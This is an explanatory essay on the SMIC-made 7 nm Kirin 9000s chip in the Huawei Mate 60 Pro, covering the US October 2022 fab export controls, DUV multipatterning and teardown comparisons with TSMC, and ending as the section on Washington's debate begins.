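# SMIC's 7-nanometre chip in the Huawei Mate 60 Pro as a test of the 2022 US controls on chip factories

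## The phone, the companies and the October 2022 rule

The Chinese company Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro smartphone on sale on 29 August 2023. The phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s, came from a Chinese factory and belonged to the generation of chips called 7 nanometre (nm). In October 2022 the United States had restricted the supply of tools, parts and expertise to Chinese factories that make logic chips (which process data rather than store it) at the 16/14 nm generation or finer. So a chip roughly two generations past the American threshold was on sale less than eleven months after the restrictions took effect. People have disagreed ever since about whether this means the restrictions failed.

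Huawei released the phone without advertising, two weeks before a launch date of 12 September, according to *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* by TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to study them. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary and the official in charge of the export controls, was in China at the time. Huawei's press office said the day marked the shipment of 100 million phones in the Mate series, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Gong Launched by Huawei*. The state-run Global Times, however, remarked on the overlap with Raimondo's trip in an editorial, as Asia Business Daily's *China's Huawei 'Surprise Launch' Smartphone* reported. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) quoted with approval the China commentator Bill Bishop, who called the launch an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo". The timing guaranteed that Washington would notice, though the motive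 makes little difference to the argument about the controls.

Huawei's product page gave almost no information about the chip, promising only better communication and a steadier network connection (CNN, 2023). Within days TechInsights had opened a phone and identified the processor as a 7 nm part from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. On 5 September a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, whether this proved that the export controls were failing or that someone was violating them. He declined to comment until the government knew more about "precisely its character and composition", according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He added that the United States should in any case keep to a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Raimondo was blunter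 a month later, telling a Senate committee that the news was "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed "different tools" (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*).

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, conceded in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that the phone itself was not a major security problem, but said that what its chip indicated about China's factories was. The concern is that those factories could help China make artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Most weapons use older chips with larger features, as Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch pointed out in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, whereas AI chips usually need 7 nm or better. A factory that can make 7 nm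 phone processors has much of the capability needed to make AI processors, and Allen assumed that the Chinese military would get access to whatever that factory could produce.

### The companies

Huawei is best known in Washington for telecommunications networks, but in the 2010s it also became one of the world's largest phone makers. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs its processors. HiSilicon has no factory, so, like Apple, it pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them.

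For years that foundry was TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the world leader in contract chipmaking. According to CSIS, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors in late 2018, and TSMC made the chips for both. SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, is the nearest Chinese equivalent. It is based in Shanghai, partly state-owned, and China's most advanced maker of logic chips. It was well behind TSMC, which was already producing 7 nm chips in volume by the time SMIC began offering 14 nm chips in 2019.

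### Nodes, wafers and light

A node is the label for a generation of manufacturing processes, such as 14 nm or 7 nm. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) The number once gave the rough length of a transistor's gate, which switches the current on and off, but the names have since shrunk faster than the features, and the label now matches no single length. Engineers instead compare processes by pitch, the distance from one line or transistor feature to the next identical one. The tightest wires on a typical 7 nm chip have a pitch of about 40 nm. A smaller node still packs more transistors into the same area, and they do the same work on less energy. Huawei could not simply fall back on older chips because a 5G phone built around a 28 or 14 nm processor would be larger, cost more to make and drain its battery faster, according to CSIS. The label "16/14 nm" refers to a single generation,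 which TSMC named 16 nm and Intel and Samsung named 14 nm. At this generation, most manufacturers also switched from transistors that lie flat in the silicon to FinFETs, in which the channel that carries the current stands up as a thin fin with the gate wrapped around it.

Chip factories, or fabs, make chips on wafers, which are polished discs of silicon that measure 300 mm across in a modern fab. The fab builds the transistors first and then the wiring above them. A deposition tool lays down a thin film, the fab coats it with a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. After development, an etching tool removes the film that the coating no longer protects, and other machines measure and inspect the result. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. The finished wafer holds several hundred phone processors, which the manufacturer tests and cuts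 apart. The share that work is the yield. The industry measures a fab's output in wafers per month. The American controls rely on the fact that a fab needs more than lithography, which gets most of the public attention. A fab is also in trouble if it cannot buy the right deposition tool or repair the one it has.

How fine a pattern a fab can print in one exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of light its lithography machine uses. The deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines relevant here use 193 nm light and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes, use 13.5 nm light. Schleich and Reinsch associate DUV machines with chips from 28 down to 14 nm, but a fab can use them to reach 7 nm by building one fine layer from several coarser exposures, a technique called multipatterning. TSMC did this to reach mass production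 at 7 nm by 2018 without EUV. According to Allen, EUV adds reliability, speed and scale, and therefore lowers cost. Lacking EUV made 7 nm harder for SMIC to reach, but still possible.

### How Huawei lost TSMC and SMIC went without EUV

Allen's paper for CSIS traces the US measures that preceded the October 2022 rule. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its register of organisations to which exports need a licence. The original stated reason was that Huawei had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions and obstructed the investigation. Officials also cited national security, with 5G networks in mind rather than phones.

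Huawei could still get chips after the listing. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx made many of their chips outside the United States. The controls did not then cover those chips, and the companies kept selling them to Huawei. HiSilicon designed replacements for American chips using American design software, and foreign foundries made them on American equipment. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained that Huawei was working around the restrictions through an effort "still dependent on U.S. technologies".

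The department used that dependence in May 2020, when it revised the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad. The law applies to a foreign article if the article is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC's fabs depended heavily on such equipment, so TSMC could no longer make HiSilicon's designs without a licence. For a few months Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, and it stockpiled them. In August 2020 the department closed that route as well by widening the rule to all chips made with US technology and sold to Huawei. TSMC stopped producing Huawei's 7 nm 5G chips in September.

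The 2020 measures hurt Huawei, whose worldwide revenue fell 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021. The company sold Honor, which held most of its consumer phone business, and saved its stock of chips for networks and premium phones. By the third quarter of 2022 it had reportedly used up its 7 nm chips. Early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. The measures had worked, by any ordinary standard, because Huawei had no alternative to TSMC. The Mate 60 Pro was a shock largely because Huawei now seemed to have one.

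The United States needed diplomacy to keep EUV machines away from SMIC, since no American company sells a complete one. Industry sources told Allen that ASML had been ready to ship EUV machines to China and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European laboratories such as IMEC in Belgium. The Trump administration pressed the Dutch government during 2019 and 2020 and reportedly reached an informal understanding with it early in 2020. The Netherlands needed no new law to block the sales, because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on sensitive goods. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence for each sale to China, which the government could withhold. In December 2020 the United States also added SMIC to the Entity List, but on terms that still let it buy most of what it wanted.

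By the autumn of 2022, Huawei had lost its foundry, and SMIC had DUV machines but no EUV machines. By July 2022 at the latest, SMIC was already selling simple 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining.

### What the rule says about chip factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released its new rule on 7 October 2022. Much of it covers finished products, mainly AI chips above a certain performance and the supercomputers that use them. The rest, the fab controls, covers chip factories. The fab controls specify what suppliers, whether companies or individuals, may not send or do without a licence. They do not stop a Chinese customer from buying a 7 nm phone chip abroad, because the 16/14 nm threshold applies to factories rather than to chips on sale. The controls on equipment and factories took effect on the day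 of release. BIS skipped the usual public notice and comment, citing urgency.

One of the fab controls is a new entry, 3B090, in the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that need licences (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It covers eleven kinds of deposition equipment, along with specially designed parts and accessories, but no lithography machines. A supplier needs a licence to send anything in the entry to China, regardless of which factory is buying or what it plans to make. The entry includes equipment for electroplating cobalt, equipment that can fill a gap with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void more than 3 nm across, and tools that deposit, one atomic layer at a time, the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches. Jobs like these become hard when contacts and wires get very narrow, so the tools are a fair marker of an advanced fab.

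The end-use control in section 744.23 works on a different principle. It covers any item at all that is subject to US export regulations, from an etching machine down to a replacement valve, and what triggers it is the exporter's knowledge of where the item is going. A licence is necessary if the exporter knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a fab in China that makes any of the following:

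- logic chips with non-planar transistors (FinFETs and their successors), or at a node of 16/14 nm or less;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND, the flash memory that phones use for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The logic threshold is better drafted than it looks because it depends partly on whether a chip's transistors have fins, which can be checked under a microscope. A company could avoid a control based only on node names by relabelling its process. The test also applies to the whole facility, so once a fab makes one kind of chip beyond the threshold, American supplies for anything it makes need a licence, including its older products.

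BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, unless the fab belongs to a company headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, in which case it decides case by case. No licence exceptions apply. BIS can also tell an individual supplier that sales to a particular customer need a licence, so it doesn't have to prove what the supplier knew. The same section covers items for producing chipmaking equipment in China, so that a fab cut off from American tools could not easily turn to Chinese ones built from American parts.

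"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in everyday speech. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities may infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, as Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, explained to its staff. A separate provision covers a narrower range of goods: the equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the control list. A seller who knows that such an item is going to a Chinese fab, but does not know whether the fab crosses any of the three thresholds, needs a licence. No licence is needed if the seller reasonably believes that the fab makes only older chips, at least for equipment outside 3B090 that needs no licence on other grounds. BIS advised suppliers to get a statement of end use from the customer and to evaluate "all other available information", so their assessment depends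 heavily on what the customer chooses to tell them.

The remaining control applies to people. Section 744.6 of the regulations already restricted what "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, could do to support foreign weapons programmes. In the October 2022 rule, BIS informed them that work for advanced Chinese fabs could amount to such support. Since 12 October 2022 a US person has needed a licence to ship, help ship or service even wholly foreign goods in three situations: when the person knows that the goods will serve a fab beyond the thresholds, when the goods are chipmaking items for a fab whose node the person does not know, and when the goods match the 3B090 list, whoever the user is. BIS cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which in its view makes it too difficult to tell a civilian chip line from a military one. The provision's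 practical force comes from its coverage of servicing, because chipmaking machines need constant attention from their manufacturers. Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS in October 2022, describes American suppliers' engineers working on site, giving advice, tracing faults and making repairs.

BIS forecast that the whole rule would generate about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, with only 80 coming from the factory provisions: 50 from the equipment list, 25 from the end-use control and 5 from the limits on US persons. These figures don't show how much trade was at stake, because a presumption of denial gives suppliers little reason to apply.

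The fab controls also lacked a foreign direct product rule, the instrument that had cut Huawei off from TSMC. The October 2022 rule's new foreign direct product provisions covered only advanced computing chips, supercomputers and 28 organisations already on the Entity List, and SMIC was not one of the 28. The October 2022 rule therefore did not stop a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker from selling to SMIC if it kept its American staff away from the deal and its machine had too little American content to fall under US regulations.

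### What the rule was meant to achieve

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in the rule that, through the factory controls, it "intends to limit the PRC's ability to obtain semiconductor manufacturing capabilities" (the PRC being the People's Republic of China) to make chips "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". These uses include missiles, the modelling of nuclear explosions and surveillance. BIS also states that China's ability to make such chips "indigenously" would itself run against those interests. The BIS press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), uses "restrict" in much the same way. Neither document specifies a node to which China should fall back, a date, or a tolerable number of wafers, so even a modest slowdown would meet the stated aim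 to "limit".

Officials had also stated a more ambitious aim. For years the United States had tried to stay a fixed distance ahead of China in chips, an approach called the sliding scale. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, Sullivan said that this approach no longer suited the times and that the country should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS tied the new controls to that phrase in a public briefing on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). This aim concerns the gap between China and the leading chipmakers, so testing it means looking at TSMC's progress as well as SMIC's.

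Allen ascribed a harsher aim to the policy. In CSIS's October 2022 paper, he listed four objectives: to deny China high-end AI chips, the software to design them, the equipment to manufacture them and the components to build that equipment. He argued that in restricting manufacturing equipment, Washington had gone beyond holding China in place and was trying to "actively degrade" its technology below the level it had already reached. In his reading, the United States wanted to put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared, he restated the goal as forcing the most advanced chipmaking in China back, as far as possible, to a "pre-14 nm manufacturing level". This would happen by attrition, because machines break down and a fab without spare parts, software updates or visiting engineers would eventually have to close its best lines or convert them to older products.

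The rule's statement of purpose does not include that aim, which also has little independent support among commentators. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* repeats the four objectives but credits them to Allen, and Schleich and Reinsch, who also write of degrading current capabilities, are his colleagues. The design of the controls is better evidence. If BIS had wanted only to stop SMIC's next step, it could have barred new advanced tools and left the installed ones alone. Instead, it restricted every spare part for a fab already working at 14 nm, as well as the people who service the machines. Allen's inference from this seems sound, but it is still an inference about intentions.

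Much of the later disagreement comes from people judging the rule against different aims. If the goal was to push SMIC back behind 14 nm, the Kirin 9000s showed that the policy had failed, at least in its first year. Allen said so, pointing out that SMIC's best process had improved since October 2022 when it should have decayed. Whether the rule achieved its stated purpose is much harder to judge from one phone. A fab can reach a finer node and still be short of machines, pay far too much for each working chip, or have got there years later than it otherwise would have. And because SMIC was selling 7 nm chips before the rule existed, a new one afterwards does not by itself show that the rule limited nothing.

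## What the teardown found and how the chip was made

TechInsights published its first findings on the phone after about 24 hours of work. The Kirin 9000s die, or piece of silicon, measured 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for Huawei's earlier flagship processor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made at 5 nm. TechInsights concluded from identifying features on the new die that SMIC had made it. The firm could compare it with earlier SMIC chips because it had already examined the company's 14 nm process and the simple 7 nm chip that SMIC was making for Bitcoin miners in 2022.

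The two Kirin dies are almost the same size, but the Kirin 9000 can hold more circuitry because its 5 nm process fits more transistors into each square millimetre. The Kirin 9000 had three cores for AI tasks, but the Kirin 9000s and the other phone chips that SMIC made on the same process had two, probably to save area, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a later Huawei chip by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

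TechInsights worked out the chip's generation by measuring the pitch of the transistor gates, the fins and the wires in the lowest metal layers. These features were finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than in the 5 nm chips TechInsights had seen, so it classed the chip as 7 nm. SMIC calls the process N+2, the second after its 14 nm generation, and the mining chip used the first, N+1.

TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry and that could make all the parts of a complete phone processor. One of those parts is SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM is hard to make because it consists of millions of copies of one tiny cell, packed as tightly as the process allows, and small variations between transistors can stop a cell from holding its data.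 The mining chip was easier to make partly because it tolerated such variations better.

### What a teardown can and cannot measure

In a teardown, analysts remove the packaging, photograph the die, slice it along and across the fins, and examine the slices under an electron microscope. This mostly shows them the chip's geometry, such as how far apart the wires are and what shape the fins have. With further instruments, they can also identify which metals the factory used. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their figures are approximate because they measured features a few nanometres across from a handful of cuts. In one metal layer of a TSMC chip, where the pitch should be about 40 nm, they measured about 43 nm, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse.

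A finished wire looks much the same whichever company's equipment made it. When people asked about the mining chip in 2022, TechInsights' Jason Abt replied in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that the firm's analysis showed structures, materials and dimensions, but that there was no way to identify the specific tools used to make them. This seriously limits what a teardown can show about the October 2022 rule, which restricts tools. A microscope image of the Kirin 9000s can't show whether SMIC used an American deposition machine bought in 2020, one bought in 2023, or a Chinese substitute.

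Even the absence of EUV is inferred rather than observed directly in the chip. Ahmad and Wagner could tell from their own slices how many times a factory had subdivided a pattern, but they declined to say which wavelength of light had made any layer. The inference rests on the export record, since ASML never had a licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and on the chip's dimensions, which DUV can produce. Both pieces of evidence are solid, so nobody in this debate seriously disputes the conclusion.

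TechInsights' teardown of the Mate 60 Pro also couldn't measure SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, because phones on sale contain only chips that passed testing. Abt expected SMIC's 7 nm output to be "very limited", but he based this on the general difficulty of working without EUV.

### Why one exposure is not enough

The difficulty begins with optics. The pattern that a lithography machine projects comes from a mask, a plate that blocks light in some places and lets it through in others. The finest set of parallel lines the machine can print follows from a short formula:

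half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, so it equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The last factor, k1, covers everything else, such as the angle of the illumination and the chemistry of the coating. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives a physical limit of 0.25.

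That floor exists because a mask with closely spaced lines splits the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the lines get closer together. The lens has to catch at least two of the beams to form an image of the lines. When k1 falls below 0.25, even the best arrangement of lamp and lens catches only one, and the light reaching the wafer is uniform.

The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The smallest half-pitch they can print in a single exposure is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, or 35.7 nm. The smallest pitch is therefore just under 72 nm.

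Factories stop slightly short of the theoretical limit, because the image there is too faint to survive small errors in focus or dose. *22nm-node logic lithography at the boundary of the resolution limit* (Kim, Holmes and colleagues, 2010) puts the practical floor for k1 at about 0.28, which gives a pitch of 80 nm. ASML's product page for a DUV machine of the relevant type, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, lists a half-pitch of 38 nm with illumination suited to lines running in one direction and 40 nm with a more flexible form, so a pitch of 76 to 80 nm.

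The tightest wires on a 7 nm chip have a pitch of 40 nm, half the smallest pitch a DUV machine can print in a single exposure. The gates are also too close together for it to print in one exposure. EUV light has about a fourteenth of the wavelength of DUV light, so an EUV machine can print such lines in a single exposure even though its numerical aperture is much smaller. A factory without an EUV machine has to use multipatterning.

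### How a factory prints finer lines than the machine can

The most direct method, called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), divides one layer's pattern between two masks. Suppose a factory wants wires 20 nm wide with gaps of 20 nm, a pitch of 40 nm. The first mask carries every second wire, so its pitch is 80 nm and one exposure can print it. The factory etches these lines into a hard film, coats the wafer again and exposes the second mask, which has the same pitch but is shifted 40 nm to one side. After another etch the film contains both sets of lines, and a final etch transfers the whole pattern into the layer beneath. A third mask allows finer pitches but adds another round of coating, exposure and etching.

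LELE requires the second exposure to line up precisely with the first, which EEJournal (2014) called the big physical challenge. ASML specifies an alignment error of at most 1.6 nm for the NXT:1980Di when one machine does both exposures, and at most 2.5 nm when two matched machines share the work. If the second set of wires lands 2.5 nm too far to the right, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 22.5 and 17.5 nm. Wires on either side of a narrower gap interfere with each other more, so signals travel slightly differently from what the designers calculated. A much larger error can short two wires together.

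Self-aligned double patterning, or SADP, avoids this problem by letting a deposited film set the spacing. To reach the same 40 nm pitch, the factory proceeds as follows:

1. It prints temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. It deposits an even film 20 nm thick over everything, including the sides of the ridges.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a thin wall, or spacer, standing on each side of every ridge.
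4. It dissolves the ridges. Two walls now stand where there was one ridge, and the walls are 40 nm apart.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

The process needs only one exposure to create the lines, and no second mask has to line up with the first to set the pitch. But it can only produce stripes, and every wall runs in a loop around the ridge that supported it. A circuit needs wires that stop and start, so the factory adds another mask to block or cut the pattern, as Abercrombie of Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip-design software, explained in a guide to the technique. SADP also has its own form of error. If the ridges come out 22 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip equipment, calls this variation pitch walking in *Advanced Patterning* and warns that it can harm a chip's speed, power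 efficiency or signal quality.

For features closer together than about 38 to 40 nm, doubling once is not enough, but the factory can double again, a process called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018) describes how Intel used it for the fins of a chip in this class. Intel started with ridges at a pitch of 136 nm, which a DUV machine can comfortably expose. A first set of walls halved the pitch to 68 nm. Intel etched the pattern of those walls into a second sacrificial layer to make new ridges, then built walls on these for a final pitch of 34 nm. This took only four more steps than SADP, three of etching and one of deposition, and no extra exposure for the lines.

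The process is almost as cheap as it sounds for plain rows of fins, but cutting the lines adds cost. When lines are 34 nm apart, each cut has to remove one line without damaging those beside it. These cuts are too small and too close together for one DUV exposure, so the factory has to spread them over several masks. Any error in the first ridges or in either film also carries through to the finished pattern, where the gaps can have several different widths.

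A factory mixes these methods according to the layer. An engineer named Pan concluded that "you will not use just one technique" from a possible 7 nm process worked out by researchers from IBM and the software company Cadence. The process, described in Tech Design Forum's *The road to 7nm sees patterning multiply*, used SAQP for the fins and the first layer of wires, SADP for the gates, and several rounds of litho-etch for short metal links.

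### What the extra steps cost

Each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below. A contact that should land on a wire 20 nm wide may miss part of it if the edge of either is out of place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up* describes edge placement error (EPE) as the difference between the features a designer intended and the ones the factory printed. With a single exposure, the error comes mainly from the size of the printed feature and its alignment to the layer below. With multipatterning, each extra mask, film and etch adds to the error. In a paper from Beijing, *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, Ai, Su and colleagues (2026) wrote that analysing this error had become more important than ever, and offered a statistical way to find which step contributes most.

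Making 7 nm chips without EUV also takes more masks and exposures. SMIC's process has more than 60 layers of lithography, about 40 of them critical, according to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), which SemiAnalysis published two weeks after the phone went on sale. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a figure of up to 34 patterning steps for 7 nm without EUV, presumably counting only the difficult ones. A layer that needs two exposures takes twice the scanner time, so the same number of scanners turns out fewer wafers, and scanners are the machines a fab is least able to replace. Each wafer also takes longer to finish because of the extra masks and measurements, according to SEMI's *Changes and Challenges Abound in Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

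A longer process also tends to yield fewer working chips, even when every operation is well controlled, because each one can introduce defects. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of operations, any of which can drop a speck of dust on a wafer or etch a little too deep. As an invented example, if 500 steps each ruined one chip in a thousand, 61 per cent of the chips would survive. Another hundred steps would reduce this to 55 per cent. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, a September 2023 article for TechInsights, Dick James accordingly expected longer production times and "probably lower" yields from DUV at 7 nm, but insisted that DUV was perfectly capable of the job.

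The multipatterning methods SADP and SAQP replace fine lithography with deposition and etching, so a factory without EUV depends more on tools for those steps, an area where American companies are strong. The lack of EUV therefore made SMIC more exposed to the rest of the controls, provided that those controls reached the tools it was using.

### TSMC and Intel had done it before

Chipmakers had made 7 nm chips without EUV before SMIC did. Much of the surprise in 2023 came from a belief that EUV was required. James traced this belief among the press and politicians to the publicity around the ban on EUV sales.

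TSMC's first 7 nm process, in mass production from April 2018, is the clearest case of 7 nm chips made with DUV alone. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* lists how TSMC made each layer. The fins, at a pitch of 30 nm, needed quadruple patterning. The gates, at 57 nm, and the five lowest layers of wiring, at 40 nm, needed double patterning. The wiring from the sixth layer upwards, with a finest pitch of 76 nm, needed only a single exposure. A pitch of 40 nm is about the finest that one round of doubling can give, and TSMC chose it for the lowest wiring layers to avoid a second round. TSMC brought in EUV only in 2019, in a variant called N7+, and then for just four critical layers, according to WikiChip.

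Intel's 10 nm chips were in the same class as TSMC's 7 nm chips but harder to make. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) measured a gate pitch of 54 nm, a metal pitch of 36 nm and a density of 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, which made the process tighter than TSMC's. Double patterning cannot produce a 36 nm metal pitch, so Intel had to use SAQP. Semiconductor Digest (2017) had called that choice "really ambitious" before Intel confirmed it. The process came years late, and TechInsights described the first product as "long-awaited".

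GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, also planned a 7 nm process that would begin with DUV, but abandoned it in August 2018. Samsung waited for EUV and started 7 nm production with it in 2019. Of the four large companies that had tried to reach this generation, two had succeeded without EUV, and none was working under export controls. SMIC's chip was therefore physically plausible, though still a considerable piece of engineering.

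SMIC benefited from knowing that a solution existed and, according to Patel and colleagues, employed engineers who had worked at TSMC. But the dimensions show that its process is not a straight copy of TSMC's. TechInsights sells its full measurements to subscribers, so the N+2 figures below come from Ahmad and Wagner, who compared N+2 with SMIC's next process, N+3. They state some N+2 dimensions directly, and the others can be calculated from the percentage changes they give. For example, they report that N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm, 9.5 per cent smaller than N+2's, so the N+2 pitch is 57 divided by 0.905, or 63 nm. The TSMC figures come from WikiChip Fuse.

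| | SMIC N+2 | TSMC's first 7 nm process |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm (derived) | 57 nm |
| Finest metal pitch | about 40 nm (derived) | 40 nm |
| Pitch of metal layer M2 | about 42 nm (derived) | 40 nm |
| Pitch of metal layer M3 | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million (derived) | about 91 million |
| Area of one SRAM cell | about 0.032 µm² (derived) | 0.027 µm² |
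| Layers that use EUV | none | none |

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, which are short strips of transistors with a power line along the top and another along the bottom. The TSMC column describes the company's high-density cells. TSMC also offered taller, faster ones.

SMIC's gates are about a tenth further apart than TSMC's and its cells are 5 per cent taller, but its density is slightly higher because it saved space between the cells. Neighbouring cells need an isolating break, which is two gates wide in the older design and one in the newer. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found the newer, narrower break already in N+1, and TSMC did not adopt it until after its first 7 nm process. If N+2 kept it, which is very likely since N+3 has it too, a simple cell with two gates is three gate pitches wide at SMIC (189 nm) and four at TSMC (228 nm).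 Larger cells gain less from this, so over a whole chip the two densities are nearly equal.

The derived density is somewhat uncertain because it scales down Ahmad and Wagner's figure for N+3, 113.4 million, by cell area, assuming the cells kept the same design. Jones reported that N+1 had cells six wires high and the same gate and metal pitches as TSMC's 10 nm process, 66 and 42 nm. The same scaling gives 89 million transistors for N+1, which matches the density Jones published and supports the method. Patel and colleagues also judged N+2 "a true 7nm process in terms of density".

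The memory looks less impressive. Ahmad and Wagner describe the SRAM cells of N+2 as unusually large compared with those of similar processes. The table's figure, which is derived from their estimate for N+3 and so is rougher than the rest, suggests the cells are nearly a fifth larger than TSMC's. Memory takes up a good part of a phone processor, so the Kirin 9000s probably fits less into its 107 mm² than its logic density implies.

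Cell size seems a fairer basis than gate pitch for classifying N+2, since customers pay for transistors per square millimetre. Judging by gate pitch, one could argue that N+2 is a very good 10 nm process. Peter Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports that TechInsights faced the same objection to N+1. TechInsights conceded that the pitches were relaxed but placed the process in the 7 nm group because of the size of its cells. The distinction doesn't matter for the American rule, because 10 nm is also well past the 16/14 nm threshold.

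In September 2022 Jones predicted that SMIC's obvious next step was to tighten its pitches to match TSMC's first 7 nm process, and thought this a reasonable goal for 2023. A year later SMIC had gone only part of the way. Its gate pitch had shrunk from about 66 to 63 nm, compared with TSMC's 57, and the height of its cells apparently hadn't changed. Jones had taken the wide gate pitch of N+1 as a sign that SMIC was struggling to shrink the gate, the contact beside it and the insulation between them while keeping the transistor fast. The small reduction in N+2 suggests that it was still struggling in 2023. N+2 mostly added maturity, meaning the process was dependable enough to make a large and complicated phone processor.

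### How the chip compared with its contemporaries

Patel and colleagues judged the Kirin 9000s to be on a par in speed and power consumption with Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old. Those chips, the Snapdragon 888 and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, powered many of the best Android phones of 2021 and 2022. The estimate slightly understates Huawei's lag, because phones with the Snapdragon 888 were on sale by early 2021, more than two and a half years before the Mate 60 Pro.

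Comparing whole processors is an awkward way to judge a factory because the result depends as much on the designer, and Huawei had designed its own main cores and graphics unit. Patel and colleagues therefore compared the A510, a small, power-efficient core that both Huawei and Qualcomm had licensed from the British firm Arm. Samsung made Qualcomm's version on one of its 4 nm processes, and SMIC made Huawei's on N+2. Because the core's design was the same, any difference should come mainly from the manufacturing. They found practically no difference in performance or power, which they called their most shocking finding.

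The comparison makes SMIC look better than it should because the Samsung process was weak. Patel and colleagues report that phones with the same Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 could differ in performance by more than 10 per cent, and they attribute part of the near-tie to Samsung's troubles. A core built for light work also gives little evidence of how the process behaves at high speed, where a flagship phone needs it most. Ahmad, who worked on both SemiAnalysis pieces, gave a more sober assessment in 2026. He and Wagner found that Huawei's newer chip, made on N+3, performed like three-year-old Android flagships and lagged further behind in efficiency.

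The Kirin 9000s has its 5G modem on the same die as the processor, and Patel and colleagues rated the modem as equal to Qualcomm's best at the time. James considered the chip level with Qualcomm's Snapdragons in features and a step ahead of Apple, which still used separate modem chips. But Huawei had long been strong in modem design, so the modem's quality is weak evidence about SMIC's capabilities.

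Raimondo took the opposite view in April 2024, telling CBS News that the controls were working because the chip was "not nearly as good" as American ones and was "years behind", according to *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* (Manners, 2024). She and Patel and colleagues disagreed less about the facts than it seemed. TSMC had put a process of similar density into mass production in 2018, so SMIC's factory was about five years behind in August 2023, or four if one counts from the mining chip, but the phone processor was only about two years behind Qualcomm's. Huawei's designers account for some of the difference, as does Qualcomm's decision to have Samsung rather than TSMC make the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1.

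## Three readings in Washington: too weak, working, or too early to judge

Few people in Washington disputed the teardown, but opinions differed on what it implied for the October 2022 rule. Some concluded that the rule was too weak, others that it was working, and others that the chip had come too soon to test it. Some people took more than one of these positions. Raimondo alternated between alarm and confidence, while Allen thought both that the chip was a poor test of the policy and that an important part of the policy was failing.

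### Too weak

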